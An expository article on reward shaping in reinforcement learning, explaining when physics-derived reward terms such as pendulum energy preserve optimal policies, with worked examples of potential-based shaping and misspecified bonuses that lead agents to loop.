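# Reward shaping with physics-derived terms: when it preserves optimal behaviour and how weighted reward sums misspecify goals

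## Rewards, optimal behaviour and the physical terms designers add

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. After every action it receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward over time. Engineers use the method to train controllers for legged robots, vehicles and industrial plant. The reward for these machines is rarely based on the goal alone, because designers add terms from physics, such as the energy of the mechanism, the torque of its motors, the distance from a target or a measure of how stable the motion is. Some of these terms only speed up learning, but others change which behaviour is best, whether or not the designer meant them to.

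The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum:

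G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts relative to the same reward one step earlier. The discount compounds at each step, so even a γ close to 1 can greatly reduce the weight of later rewards. Andrejev (2026), in *Lyapunov Exponent as Physics-Informed Dense Reward*, trained a pendulum controller with γ = 0.99 and steps of 5 milliseconds, so a reward half a second (100 steps) away counted about 37% as much as an immediate one.

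Chance may affect both the motion and the choice of action, so policies are compared by their expected return. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and a problem can have several. Control engineers usually minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that a reward is just a negative cost. With either convention, a policy is optimal only for a particular reward function, so changing the reward can change the best policy for the same machine.

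### A pendulum with a weak motor

One small machine can carry most of the argument: a mass m at the end of a light rod of length l, hanging from a pivot where a motor applies a torque u. The task is to swing the mass up and hold it there. Let θ be the angle from the hanging position, so that θ = 0 is straight down and θ = π is upright, and let θ̇ be the angular velocity. The mechanical energy, kinetic plus potential, is

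E = ½ml²θ̇² + mgl(1 − cos θ)

where g is the acceleration of gravity. Hanging at rest, the pendulum has energy 0; upright at rest it has 2mgl. (Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, measures potential energy from the height of the pivot instead, which lowers every value by mgl and changes nothing else.)

The task is easy with a strong motor but harder when the torque limit is below mgl, the most torque that gravity can exert on the rod. For a 1 kg mass on a 1 m rod, with g rounded to 10 m/s², gravity can exert up to 10 N·m. If the motor is limited to 2 N·m, a steady push from rest lifts the pendulum only to about 23° before it falls back. The motor therefore has to build up energy over several swings. Tedrake derives that, without friction, energy changes at the rate uθ̇, so torque in the direction of motion adds energy and torque against it removes energy. Reaching the upright position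 takes 20 joules, and a torque of 2 N·m supplies at most 2 joules per radian travelled, so the pendulum must cover at least 10 radians, back and forth, before it can stand at the top.

A pendulum can have the right energy without being upright, since it also has 20 joules when it passes through the bottom at 6.3 radians per second. Tedrake gives a simple controller that drives the energy to the upright value and so carries the pendulum to the top, but a small disturbance there can send it round the full circle again. A different controller has to take over to balance it.

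### Why the goal alone is often hard to learn from

The task reward states what the designer wants, before any terms are added to help learning. For the pendulum, the plainest version is the default in RL CSuite, a set of test environments, where the reward is 1 when the pendulum is near upright and 0 otherwise. This reward is hard to misread, but it gives an untrained agent almost no guidance. An agent that starts at the bottom and tries random torques gets a long run of zeros, which gives it no basis for preferring one torque over another. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the same problem for goals scored 0 on success and −1 otherwise, because every step scores −1 until the first success and the learning algorithm has no useful gradient to follow.

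Researchers call such rewards sparse. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines reward density as the share of possible transitions that pay more than the base reward. A problem has sparse rewards when that share is above zero but far below one, with no exact cut-off. The same paper argues that sparsity alone is a poor guide to how hard a task is, and an experiment in *SuPLE* (Nguyen, Polani and Tiomkin, 2024) is consistent with this.

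They trained controllers for three systems: a single pendulum, a pole on a cart, and a double pendulum. Every run began at the natural resting position, with the links hanging down, because nobody can keep resetting a real robot to arbitrary postures. For each reward on each system, they trained ten models and tested each on five runs. The sparse reward was enough for the single pendulum. In their detailed account of the cart-pole experiment, they report that it failed, but their overview lists the cart-pole among the tasks that every reward solved. On the double pendulum, both the sparse reward and a weighted squared distance to the target failed, while a reward built from the system's dynamics succeeded. When they allowed random starting states, all the rewards worked on the double pendulum too. The difficulty therefore seems to depend more on how likely the agent is to reach a rewarded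 transition from its starting state than on the share of transitions that are rewarded.

The usual remedy is a denser reward, one that varies at every step, such as a penalty on the distance from upright. But the double pendulum result shows that a dense reward is not sufficient, and the weak-motor pendulum suggests one reason. It must swing back through the bottom, away from the target, to gain energy, and a distance penalty lowers its reward for doing so. According to the process-systems survey, distance-based rewards can create artificial local optima or pull the learned policy towards a worse strategy.

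### Guidance, or a further goal

A designer may add a physical term to a reward for two reasons. The first is to help the agent learn the task that the existing reward already defines, without adding a new goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) describe reward shaping in this sense in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper on which most later theory rests, as additional training rewards that guide the learner. The second reason is to add a goal to the task. In *Physics-informed Dyna-Style Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Control* (2021), the pendulum must swing up and stay up while using as little energy as possible, so saving energy is part of the task.

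The same quantity can serve either purpose, and which one it serves depends on the designer's intention rather than the formula. If a designer rewards the pendulum for progress towards the energy 2mgl but cares only about the upright position, the reward is guidance, and the designer would be willing to drop it once the agent had learned. If the machine is instead an arm that works beside people, the designer might penalise kinetic energy because a slow arm does less damage in a collision, and that penalty must stay permanently.

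A physical quantity may be part of the task itself. *Physics-Informed Reward Machines* (Ajeleye, Trivedi and Zamani, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must deliver coffee before it cools below a set temperature. The cooling law helps define success in this task, so it would be wrong to treat it as a hint.

A term added to guide learning should leave the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property called policy invariance. Ng and colleagues proved that terms of the form γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) always have this property, where the potential Φ is any function that gives each state a number. A term that adds a further goal should be able to change the optimal policy. If an effort penalty never did so, the best policy would use as much effort as before. The designer has to decide how much the new goal should count against the old one and express that as a weight, which is commonly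 chosen by trial and error.

*Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of term in one reward but treats them separately in the theory. It uses mechanical energy as a potential, which preserves the optimal policy, and subtracts a squared-action penalty weighted by λ, which is intended to change it. With a finite number of policies, a small enough positive λ can leave the best one unchanged, so the paper's claim that the optimal policy differs whenever λ is above zero is slightly too strong, but the distinction between the two terms is sound. When a term meant as guidance in effect gives the agent a new goal, the reward is misspecified, meaning that its optimal policy is not the behaviour the designer intended.

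### Four kinds of physical term

Designers add many kinds of physical terms to rewards. *A Survey on Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists, among others, a walking robot's reward that sums several gait characteristics and a reward with two physical targets, operating cost and energy self-sufficiency. Sorting the terms by what they depend on helps answer questions about optimal behaviour.

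Some physical terms are **functions of the state**, and mechanical energy is the main example. For the pendulum, it depends only on the angle θ and angular velocity θ̇, not on what the motor is doing at that moment.

**Costs on the action** depend on what the motor does. The standard one is the effort penalty, a weight λ times squared torque. People call both this penalty and mechanical energy "energy", but E is energy stored in the pendulum, while squared torque stands in for energy that the motor consumes. For example, a motor that holds the rod still at an angle adds no mechanical energy but incurs the effort penalty at every step. Such costs predate their use in reinforcement learning. Vernade and colleagues recall the linear-quadratic regulator, a classical control method whose cost adds squared deviations of the state to squared actions, with weights that the designer picks to trade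 one against the other.

A **precision term** is a function of the state that depends on its distance from a target, such as a desired angle or position. The widely used pendulum benchmark documented in the Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* combines such errors with an effort penalty. The reward at each step is minus the sum of the squared angle from upright, 0.1 times the squared angular velocity, and 0.001 times the squared torque, with torque limited to 2. The weights are fixed, but the relative size of the penalties changes with the state. When the pendulum hangs straight down, the angle penalty is about 9.87 and the penalty for full torque is only 0.004, a ratio of nearly 2,500. Within 3.6° of upright, the penalty for full torque is larger than the angle penalty.

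**Stability measures.** A Lyapunov function is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and never increases while the system follows a given policy, so it acts as a generalised distance to the target. The pendulum's energy is a Lyapunov function for the hanging position if the motor is off and there is friction. It is not one for the upright position, where it should be zero but is higher than in any other resting state. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a reward that increases as such a function gets smaller, with penalties for the function falling too slowly and for the squared input.

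A Lyapunov exponent measures the average exponential rate at which two almost identical trajectories separate. Small differences grow if it is positive and die out if it is negative. Near upright with the motor off, the 1 m pendulum has a largest exponent of √(g/l), about 3.2 per second, so a small lean grows almost threefold every third of a second. Researchers disagree about which sign to reward. Nguyen and colleagues reward positive exponents because they want the agent to find the most sensitive states, and upright is one. Andrejev rewards negative exponents because he wants the controlled motion to be stable. An exponent also has to be measured over a stretch of motion. Andrejev used a quarter of a second, and had to enlarge the state to 250 numbers, 50 time steps of five measurements each, so that the reward would still depend on the state alone.

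Real rewards mix these kinds of terms. The pendulum task in MotrixLab, a training toolkit, adds an upright reward and a target-energy term, then subtracts penalties on squared velocity, squared control and sudden changes of control. The documentation calls the energy term "shaping", but a term with that label can still change the optimal policy. Lyapunov terms can't be assumed to preserve it either. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) finds that performance under Lyapunov-inspired shaping is sensitive to the weights and to assumptions about discounting.

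### Scaling the whole reward and scaling one term

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant c never changes which policies are optimal, because it multiplies every policy's return by c and so keeps the policies in the same order. Ng and colleagues mention this invariance as one already familiar from utility theory. A designer can therefore convert the whole reward from joules to kilojoules without changing the goal.

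Multiplying a single term has no such guarantee. Suppose the pendulum's reward is 1 for each step it is upright, minus λ times the squared torque at every step, with γ = 0.99. Suppose also that a policy swings the pendulum up in 100 steps at the full torque of 2 and then, in the ideal case, balances it with no torque. Its discounted task reward is 36.6 and its discounted squared torque is 253.6. A policy that leaves the pendulum hanging still has a total reward of 0.

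| Reward | Swing up | Hang still | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 11.2 | 0 | Swing up |
| λ = 0.1, whole reward × 10 | 112 | 0 | Swing up |
| λ = 0.2 | −14.1 | 0 | Hang still |

The switch comes at λ ≈ 0.144. A gentler swing-up might still score above zero at λ = 0.2, but past some larger weight no swing-up does, and an agent that starts at the bottom then does best by never moving.

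Even rescaling the whole reward, which leaves the optimal policy of the original problem unchanged, can affect learning. Soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm that Nguyen and colleagues and Andrejev both used, maximises the reward plus a bonus for randomness in the policy, which encourages exploration. If the weight on that bonus is fixed, multiplying the reward by ten scales only one term of the sum, so the policy that maximises the sum can change.

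## Potential-based shaping and why it leaves the optimal policy unchanged

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known case of reward shaping gone wrong. An agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. It fell about 500 times on average before it learned to balance, according to *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998). For the ride, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent then rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that took it towards the goal and incurred no penalty on the rest.

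Randløv and Alstrøm attributed the circling to the progress reward. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, gives another possible explanation, in which the agent circles because it earns reward for balancing and a turn towards the goal risks a fall. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the problem in a task without balancing. Their agent starts in one corner of a 20 × 20 grid and receives a reward for reaching the opposite corner, plus 1 for every step right or down. Over 50 runs of 100 attempts each, the agent got worse at reaching the goal with practice because it found loops that it could repeat for the bonus.

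### A corridor with a progress bonus

The arithmetic behind these loops can be shown in a corridor with four positions, numbered 0 to 3. The agent starts at 0 and moves one position forward or back at each step. Reaching 3 gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode (one attempt from start to finish). With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the goal receives the reward on its third step, for a return of 0.9² × 2 = 1.62. An agent that never reaches the goal has a return of 0.

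If we now add a bonus of 1 for each forward step, with no penalty for steps back, walking straight to the goal returns 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 3 = 4.33. Shuttling between 0 and 1 for ever never reaches the goal but returns more, because the agent earns the bonus on every other step, for a total of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. Walking to position 2 and then shuttling between 2 and 1 returns even more, 5.74, so the optimal policy under this reward always turns back one step short of the goal.

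Potential-based shaping replaces the bonus with γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). Here, Φ is the position number, except at the goal, where the episode ends and Φ is 0.

| Step | Forward bonus | Potential-based term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| 2 to 3 (goal) | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

On the straight walk the shaping adds 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.81 × 2 = 0. On each round trip between 0 and 1 it adds 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Both returns therefore have their original values, 1.62 for the straight walk and 0 for the round trips, so walking to the goal gives the higher return.

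### Why the added terms cancel

This result doesn't depend on the corridor or on a lucky choice of Φ. Ng and colleagues proved that for any potential, every policy that is optimal with the shaping term is also optimal without it, and the other way round. The shortest proof adds up what the shaping contributes along one path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with each step discounted as usual:

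[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each state after the start appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two entries cancel. A sum of this kind "telescopes". After T steps only the ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first of these terms vanishes if the episode ends in a state where the designer has set Φ to 0. It also vanishes if the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, because γᵀ tends to 0. (A frictionless pendulum's energy has no strict upper bound, since the motor can keep adding more. But with limited torque the energy grows at most with the square of time, and γᵀ shrinks much faster, so the term still vanishes.) In each case, shaping contributes −Φ(s₀) in total.

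The policy does not affect the start state, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This result is slightly stronger than the theorem, because the gaps between policies also stay the same. A policy whose expected return is 3 below the best before shaping is still 3 below it afterwards, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. This matters in practice because a trained agent rarely reaches the exact optimum.

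The shaping term multiplies the next state's potential by the discount factor γ so that it cancels when the following step subtracts the same potential. The subtraction happens one step later, so the agent discounts it by an additional factor of γ, and the γ in γΦ(next state) makes the two amounts equal.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) works out the link with physics that the name "potential" suggests. Gravity is a conservative force, so the work done against it in lifting a mass depends only on the starting and final heights. A potential-based shaping term is the discounted counterpart, so a cyclist who returns to the starting point gains nothing from it apart from a small remainder due to discounting.

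### What the converse claims

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added term F is not potential-based, then adding it changes the optimal policy for some combinations of transition probabilities and task reward, but not necessarily all.

A small construction shows why. Choose an end state that the agent can't leave. For every other state s, define Φ(s) as minus the total that F adds when the agent goes straight from s to the end state and stays there. If F is not potential-based, there must be two states s₁ and s₂ for which F(s₁, s₂) differs from γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁). Now give the agent exactly two routes out of s₁, one direct to the end state and one through s₂. F adds −Φ(s₁) on the direct route and F(s₁, s₂) − γΦ(s₂) on the detour, and these two amounts are unequal. Call the gap d. If the task reward favours the route with the smaller addition by d/2, then F reverses the choice. (If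 F also depends on the action, two actions that lead to the same next state can earn different amounts, and the same trick works on them.)

So a designer who knows nothing about the machine or the task but wants a guarantee has to use a potential. Other terms can still be harmless in some environments. In the corridor, reducing the forward bonus from 1 to 0.5 keeps the straight walk optimal, and the optimal policy changes at a bonus of about 0.54. If the agent could stand still but never step back, a forward bonus of any size would be harmless, because the agent could collect it only three times.

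In a less artificial example, Harutyunyan and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart and rewarded it directly for pushing the cart towards the side where the pole was leaning. This bonus also encourages the agent to repeat a cycle, but it did far less damage than the one in the grid, because the task is to keep going as long as possible and a cycle of small corrections keeps the pole up. The bonus still changes the optimum, since a policy that holds the pole exactly upright is perfect for the original task but receives no bonus.

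Knowing part of the dynamics does not necessarily let a designer safely add terms that are not potential-based. The proof by Ng and colleagues allows for systems that can jump from any state to any other, which grids and pendulums cannot do. Jenner and colleagues removed that assumption. They showed that potential-based terms are still the only safe additions as long as, whenever a state can lead to two different next states, separate actions can lead to them. Every deterministic system meets this condition because each action has a single outcome. Even a perfect model of a deterministic pendulum would therefore not make another kind of term safe for every task, so the designer has to check the term against the particular task reward.

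### Energy as a potential and energy as income

The pendulum shows how much depends on the form of payment. Take the 1 kg pendulum with its 2 N·m motor, no friction and γ = 0.99, and suppose that reaching the upright position pays 10 and ends the episode. The required energy is 20 joules. To guide the agent, the designer scores how close the current energy E is to that value:

C = 1 − |E − 20|/20

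Hanging at rest scores 0, and any state with 20 joules scores 1.

Suppose first that the agent receives 0.2 × C at every step. Once the pendulum has 19 joules, the agent can switch the motor off and let it swing. The pendulum repeatedly rises to 154°, 26° short of upright, and swings back, with C = 0.95 throughout. The agent therefore receives 0.19 per step, for a discounted return of 0.19/(1 − 0.99) = 19 from that moment on. Finishing the task gives a reward of 10 and ends the per-step reward, so the optimal policy never finishes, just as in the corridor.

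Now let Φ = 0.2 × C instead, with Φ = 0 once the episode ends. Raising the energy to 19 joules earns the agent a net 0.19, valued at the moment it gets there. Each later step of free swinging loses 1% of the potential, or 0.0019, and these losses, discounted to that moment, add up to 0.19. The shaping therefore contributes 0 in total whether the pendulum hangs, swings or finishes, so the reward of 10 for finishing determines which behaviour is best.

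Adding the energy bonus directly to the reward is much less dangerous if the episode continues after success. If the task reward is 1 for every step near upright, an agent that balances the pendulum receives both that reward and the full energy bonus, because the balanced pendulum also has the right energy. The bonus might still change how the agent gets the pendulum upright, but it gives the agent no reason to stay away from the top. Whether the direct bonus is safe depends on details of the task that the designer doesn't have to work out with potential-based shaping.

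Φ can be any function of the state, so despite being called a "potential", it can include kinetic energy, as it does in Liao and colleagues' work. Squared torque can't be used in Φ because it depends on the action.

Because potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, it cannot correct mistakes in the task reward. In the earlier example with an effort weight of λ = 0.2, hanging motionless scored 0 and the full-torque swing-up scored −14.1. An energy potential of any size would leave that gap at 14.1. It could help the agent swing up during early training, but a good learner would later find that hanging motionless scores higher.

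### Weights inside a potential

Designers often want to combine several hints, such as energy and angle. If each one is a potential, their weighted sum is a potential too. For Φ = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂,

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = w₁[γΦ₁(s′) − Φ₁(s)] + w₂[γΦ₂(s′) − Φ₂(s)]

The theorem covers the left-hand side for any Φ, so no choice of w₁ and w₂ can change the optimal policy, even if one is negative. *Beyond Pixels* (2026), on learning rewards for real robots from a few demonstrations, relies on this. Its shaping combines a potential that depends on the robot's state with one that depends on an additional variable, which the task reward does not depend on. Its proof of invariance begins by treating the two as a single potential.

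Changing the effort weight λ can still change the optimal policy, because λ multiplies a term that enters the reward directly. The weights inside a potential cannot do this, but they do affect learning. With Φ = 1,000 × position in the corridor, the returns are still 1.62 for the goal and 0 for shuttling, but the first forward step now gives a reward of 900 and the step into the goal gives 2 − 2,000 = −1,998. An agent that has only just found the goal could easily estimate that it is the worst place in the corridor.

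A potential can also discourage behaviour that the task requires. Someone who wants a calm machine might reward low energy, with Φ = −E/20, although the pendulum has to gain energy to reach the top. *Reinforcement learning for port-Hamiltonian systems* (2012) describes a simulated pendulum of this type whose learned control law had false resting places, because the learning algorithm was trying to swing up in one go. The controller had to pump in energy to get past them. Under this potential, every joule gained immediately lowers the agent's reward by about 0.05. The agent gets this back later, either when the energy falls again or the episode ends at the top, or in small amounts of 1% of E/20 for each step that it keeps the energy. The total is 0 whatever the policy, since the pendulum starts at rest with no energy. But because the penalty comes first, an agent that hasn't yet learned to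 expect the later rewards may avoid building up energy at all. The optimal policy is the same as before, but the agent may take longer to find it.

### Shaping as a first guess

How does a term that cancels out help at all? Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gave a precise answer for algorithms that learn Q-values. A Q-value Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the return it will get if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. In Q-learning, the agent corrects the estimate after each step by a fraction α of the error

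r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward it received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions available there.

Wiewiora compared two learners. One starts with a table of Q-values and receives potential-based shaping. The other receives no shaping, but starts with the same table with Φ(s) added to every Q-value in state s. If both go through the same experiences with the same learning rate α, their Q-values change by the same amount at every step.

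In the corridor, the shaped learner starts with a table of zeros. On its first step, from position 0 to position 1, it receives a shaping reward of 0.9, so its error is 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.9. The other learner receives no reward, but its table already has a value of 1 for both actions at position 1, so its error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Because the errors are equal, the tables continue to differ only by Φ(s).

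Within one state this difference is the same for all actions. A learner that chooses actions by comparing Q-values in the current state therefore behaves identically in both cases. This applies to the greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest value, and to the usual exploratory rules, which either occasionally pick a random action or give higher-valued actions a higher probability that varies smoothly with value.

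The equivalence requires that both learners see the same experiences, that they choose actions using only the differences between Q-values, and that the table have a separate entry for each state and action. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and to other methods that learn from the same kind of error. If a neural network replaces the table, a designer can't simply write Φ into the starting values, so shaping may be more practical.

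Many robot controllers use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which adjusts the policy directly and trains a separate network, the critic, to estimate the value of states. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, derived a matching identity for PPO. If the critic's estimates under shaping are lower by exactly Φ, the errors that drive learning are the same as without shaping. But the critic first has to learn this difference, and the identity does not hold exactly if the software rescales rewards during training, as theirs did.

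A potential can be seen as an initial guess about which states are valuable. The ideal guess is the true value of each state under the optimal policy, which Ng and colleagues recommend approximating. In the corridor, those values are 1.62, 1.8 and 2 for positions 0, 1 and 2. With that potential, every forward step gives a total reward of exactly 0, including the goal reward, and every step back from position 1 or 2 gives a reward between −0.4 and −0.3. The agent can then act optimally without looking ahead, by always choosing the action with the highest immediate reward.

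A guess that is too pessimistic can slow learning greatly. Wiewiora cites earlier results for tasks where the agent must reach a goal region. If the initial Q-values are below their true values, the time to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic values and deterministic dynamics, it grows only polynomially, because the agent is drawn to whatever it hasn't tried. The low-energy potential gives a pessimistic guess for the states the pendulum has to pass through.

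Adding a constant c to Φ in every state except end states lowers the shaping reward by c(1 − γ) at each step that doesn't enter an end state. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, provided every episode reaches an end state or runs forever. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that a well-chosen constant can make learning more efficient by correcting a mismatch between the rewards and the initial Q-values. They also note that this approach is limited for continuous potentials, because the change in potential from one step to the next may be too small to give the shaping reward the right sign.

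This happens with the pendulum at realistic step lengths. Let Φ = E in joules, with γ = 0.99 and steps of 5 milliseconds. As the pendulum passes the bottom with 10 joules, it moves at about 4.5 radians per second, and full torque in the direction of motion adds roughly 0.045 joules in one step. The shaping reward is 0.99 × 10.045 − 10, or about −0.056, so the agent is penalised for the right action. With Φ = E − 20, the same step gives a reward of about +0.144, but coasting with the motor off also gives +0.1 and braking at full torque gives +0.056. The right action gets the highest reward in both versions. A learner whose value estimates start at zero will still treat the two versions differently, because every action it tries gives a reward below its initial estimate in the first version and above it in the second.

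### Measured effects on learning

Published gains from potential-based shaping range from large to none. Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman (2020), in *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data*, trained a simulated two-legged runner using a potential built from the positions of body parts in videos of human runners. After 12 hours of training, it ran twice as fast as the version without shaping. Because the shaping was potential-based, flaws in the human movements need not limit the final gait. Both versions were compared after the same training time, so the result measures how quickly the agent improved, not how good it could eventually become.

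The most informative robotics result comes from Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023). In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, they trained a simulated MIT Humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds. Their baseline reward encouraged the robot to track those speeds and penalised torque, jerky actions and falls. They then added three terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 m and symmetrical legs. One version gave the robot these terms directly at each step, and the other used the same three functions as potentials. They trained each version ten times, along with the baseline alone.

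All three settings reached similar performance within 1,000 training iterations. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher, but the paper calls the gain marginal. Its results were also more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.946, against 1.905 when the hints were added directly to the reward and 2.025 for the baseline. The settings differed most clearly when each hint's weight was varied from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, which hardly affected the potential-based versions. With large direct weights, the robot followed the hint and did worse on the baseline reward. The upright-torso term hurt performance most, since a running body naturally leans and sways.

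The body heights are a smaller example of the same effect. The designers had picked a target of 0.60 m by hand as a rough guide. Robots that received the height term directly ran at an average of 0.596 m, while those that received it as a potential ran at 0.639 m. Only the potential let the robot depart from the target when another height suited the running better.

This is a weaker test of the theorem because Jeon and colleagues left γ out of the shaping term, after finding that discounting there made learning unstable. They used Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), which equals the proper potential-based term plus (1 − γ)Φ(next state). With their discount factor of 0.99, this adds 1% of each hint directly to the reward at every step. The exact guarantee no longer applies, but 1% is small enough that one would still expect robustness to the weights.

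The experiment also shows that a trained policy can be far from optimal. With the baseline alone, the robots ran with their legs turned inward, probably because this kept them from falling early in training. Both kinds of shaping corrected this. If every run had found the optimal policy, the potentials could have made almost no difference to the gait. They helped because the learning algorithm finds a policy that is good but not optimal, and the potentials changed which one it found.

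Khabibullaev and Dandekar provide the best-controlled comparison using an exact version of the shaping term. They trained PPO agents to reach the far corner of a 9 × 9 grid through a single gap in either a wall or a line of lava. Each agent saw only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 patch of the grid. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest open path. They fixed the conditions and statistical tests in advance and ran ten agents per condition, 160 in all.

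On the lava task, the shortest-path potential sped up learning with both view sizes. The area under the learning curve rose by 0.27 to 0.39 compared with no shaping and with the straight-line potential, though the weakest of these comparisons only just reached statistical significance. The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit and led to more than twice as many deaths in the lava early in training. In the original experiments by Ng and colleagues, distance worked as a potential in grids without walls, where the distance in grid steps equals the length of the shortest path. With obstacles, simple distance is a poor estimate of a state's value.

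The two researchers also repeated the bicycle mistake as a control. They rewarded the agent for increases in the same potentials but did not penalize decreases. An agent can then earn a discounted total of about 2.0 by moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares, which is the same order of magnitude as the value of reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents with this bonus learned the task.

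Even with the better potential, the shortest-path one, several agents got stuck in loops on the wall task with the 5 × 5 view and never learned to reach the goal. A potential that is negative everywhere gives a small bonus for each step spent standing still. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that this bonus caused the loops, so they shifted the potential to turn it into a penalty. The loops remained, and their cause is still unknown.

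## Where the potential-based guarantee stops holding

Potential-based shaping preserves optimal behaviour only if the potential added when an agent enters a state is subtracted, at the same value, on the next step. Ordinary training code can break this cancellation in several ways, each of which leaves a calculable remainder.

### Endings that keep their potential

Over T steps, shaping adds γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) to the return. Every policy starts in the same state but may end in a different one, so γᵀΦ(s_T) can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 is one step away from two exits, in a state with potential 0. The first exit has reward 1 and potential 0, and the second has reward 0 and potential 3. The shaped return is 1 for the first exit and 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for the second, because the episode ends before another step can subtract the potential. If the designer sets both exit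 potentials to 0, the returns are again 1 and 0.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits, one with reward 100 and potential 10, the other with reward 0 and potential 1,000. Shaping makes the agent prefer the zero-reward exit whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier recommended setting the last shaping reward to 0, rather than the last potential, but the paper shows that this isn't enough, because the potential of the second-to-last state remains in the return. For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent goes from a start state with potential 0 through a lobby with potential 3 to the zero-reward exit. It gains 2.7 on entering the lobby, and no later shaping reward cancels this. If the exit's potential is set to 0 instead, the last shaping reward is −3, which is −2.7 when discounted to the start and cancels the gain.

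Giving every terminal state the same non-zero potential doesn't solve the problem either when γ is below 1. A positive potential raises the return more when the episode ends early, and a negative one lowers it more. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) includes Φ = 0 at terminal states in its definition of the shaping reward.

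Physical potentials need particular care because they are rarely 0 where the task ends. For example, the pendulum's energy at the top is 20 joules. *PhysEDA* (2026) uses a physics-derived potential to guide circuit layout, and its proof of policy invariance ends with a shaping correction that depends on the final layout. Unless every finished layout has potential 0, that correction rewards some layouts more than others. The harm may be small because the potential is built to correlate with the simulator's score, but that correlation does not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

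When terminal potentials are set to 0 and Φ is negative everywhere else, a step into any terminal state earns a shaping reward of −Φ(s), which is positive even when that state is a failure. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated that in their lava grid, with the straight-line potential, a step into the lava halfway to the goal earns about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. Over a whole episode the shaping adds the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never optimal. But an agent that has barely begun to learn responds to the larger immediate reward. They therefore predicted extra early deaths with the straight-line potential, and then found them.

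### Time limits

Many episodes stop because time runs out, not because the agent has reached an end state. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement-learning environments, calls the first case truncation and the second termination. No reward can follow a termination, so the learner values the final state at 0. After a truncation, the agent could have continued, so the learner adds its estimate of the remaining return, which is known as bootstrapping. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls it a common mistake to treat a time-out as a termination, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the same distinction as standard practice.

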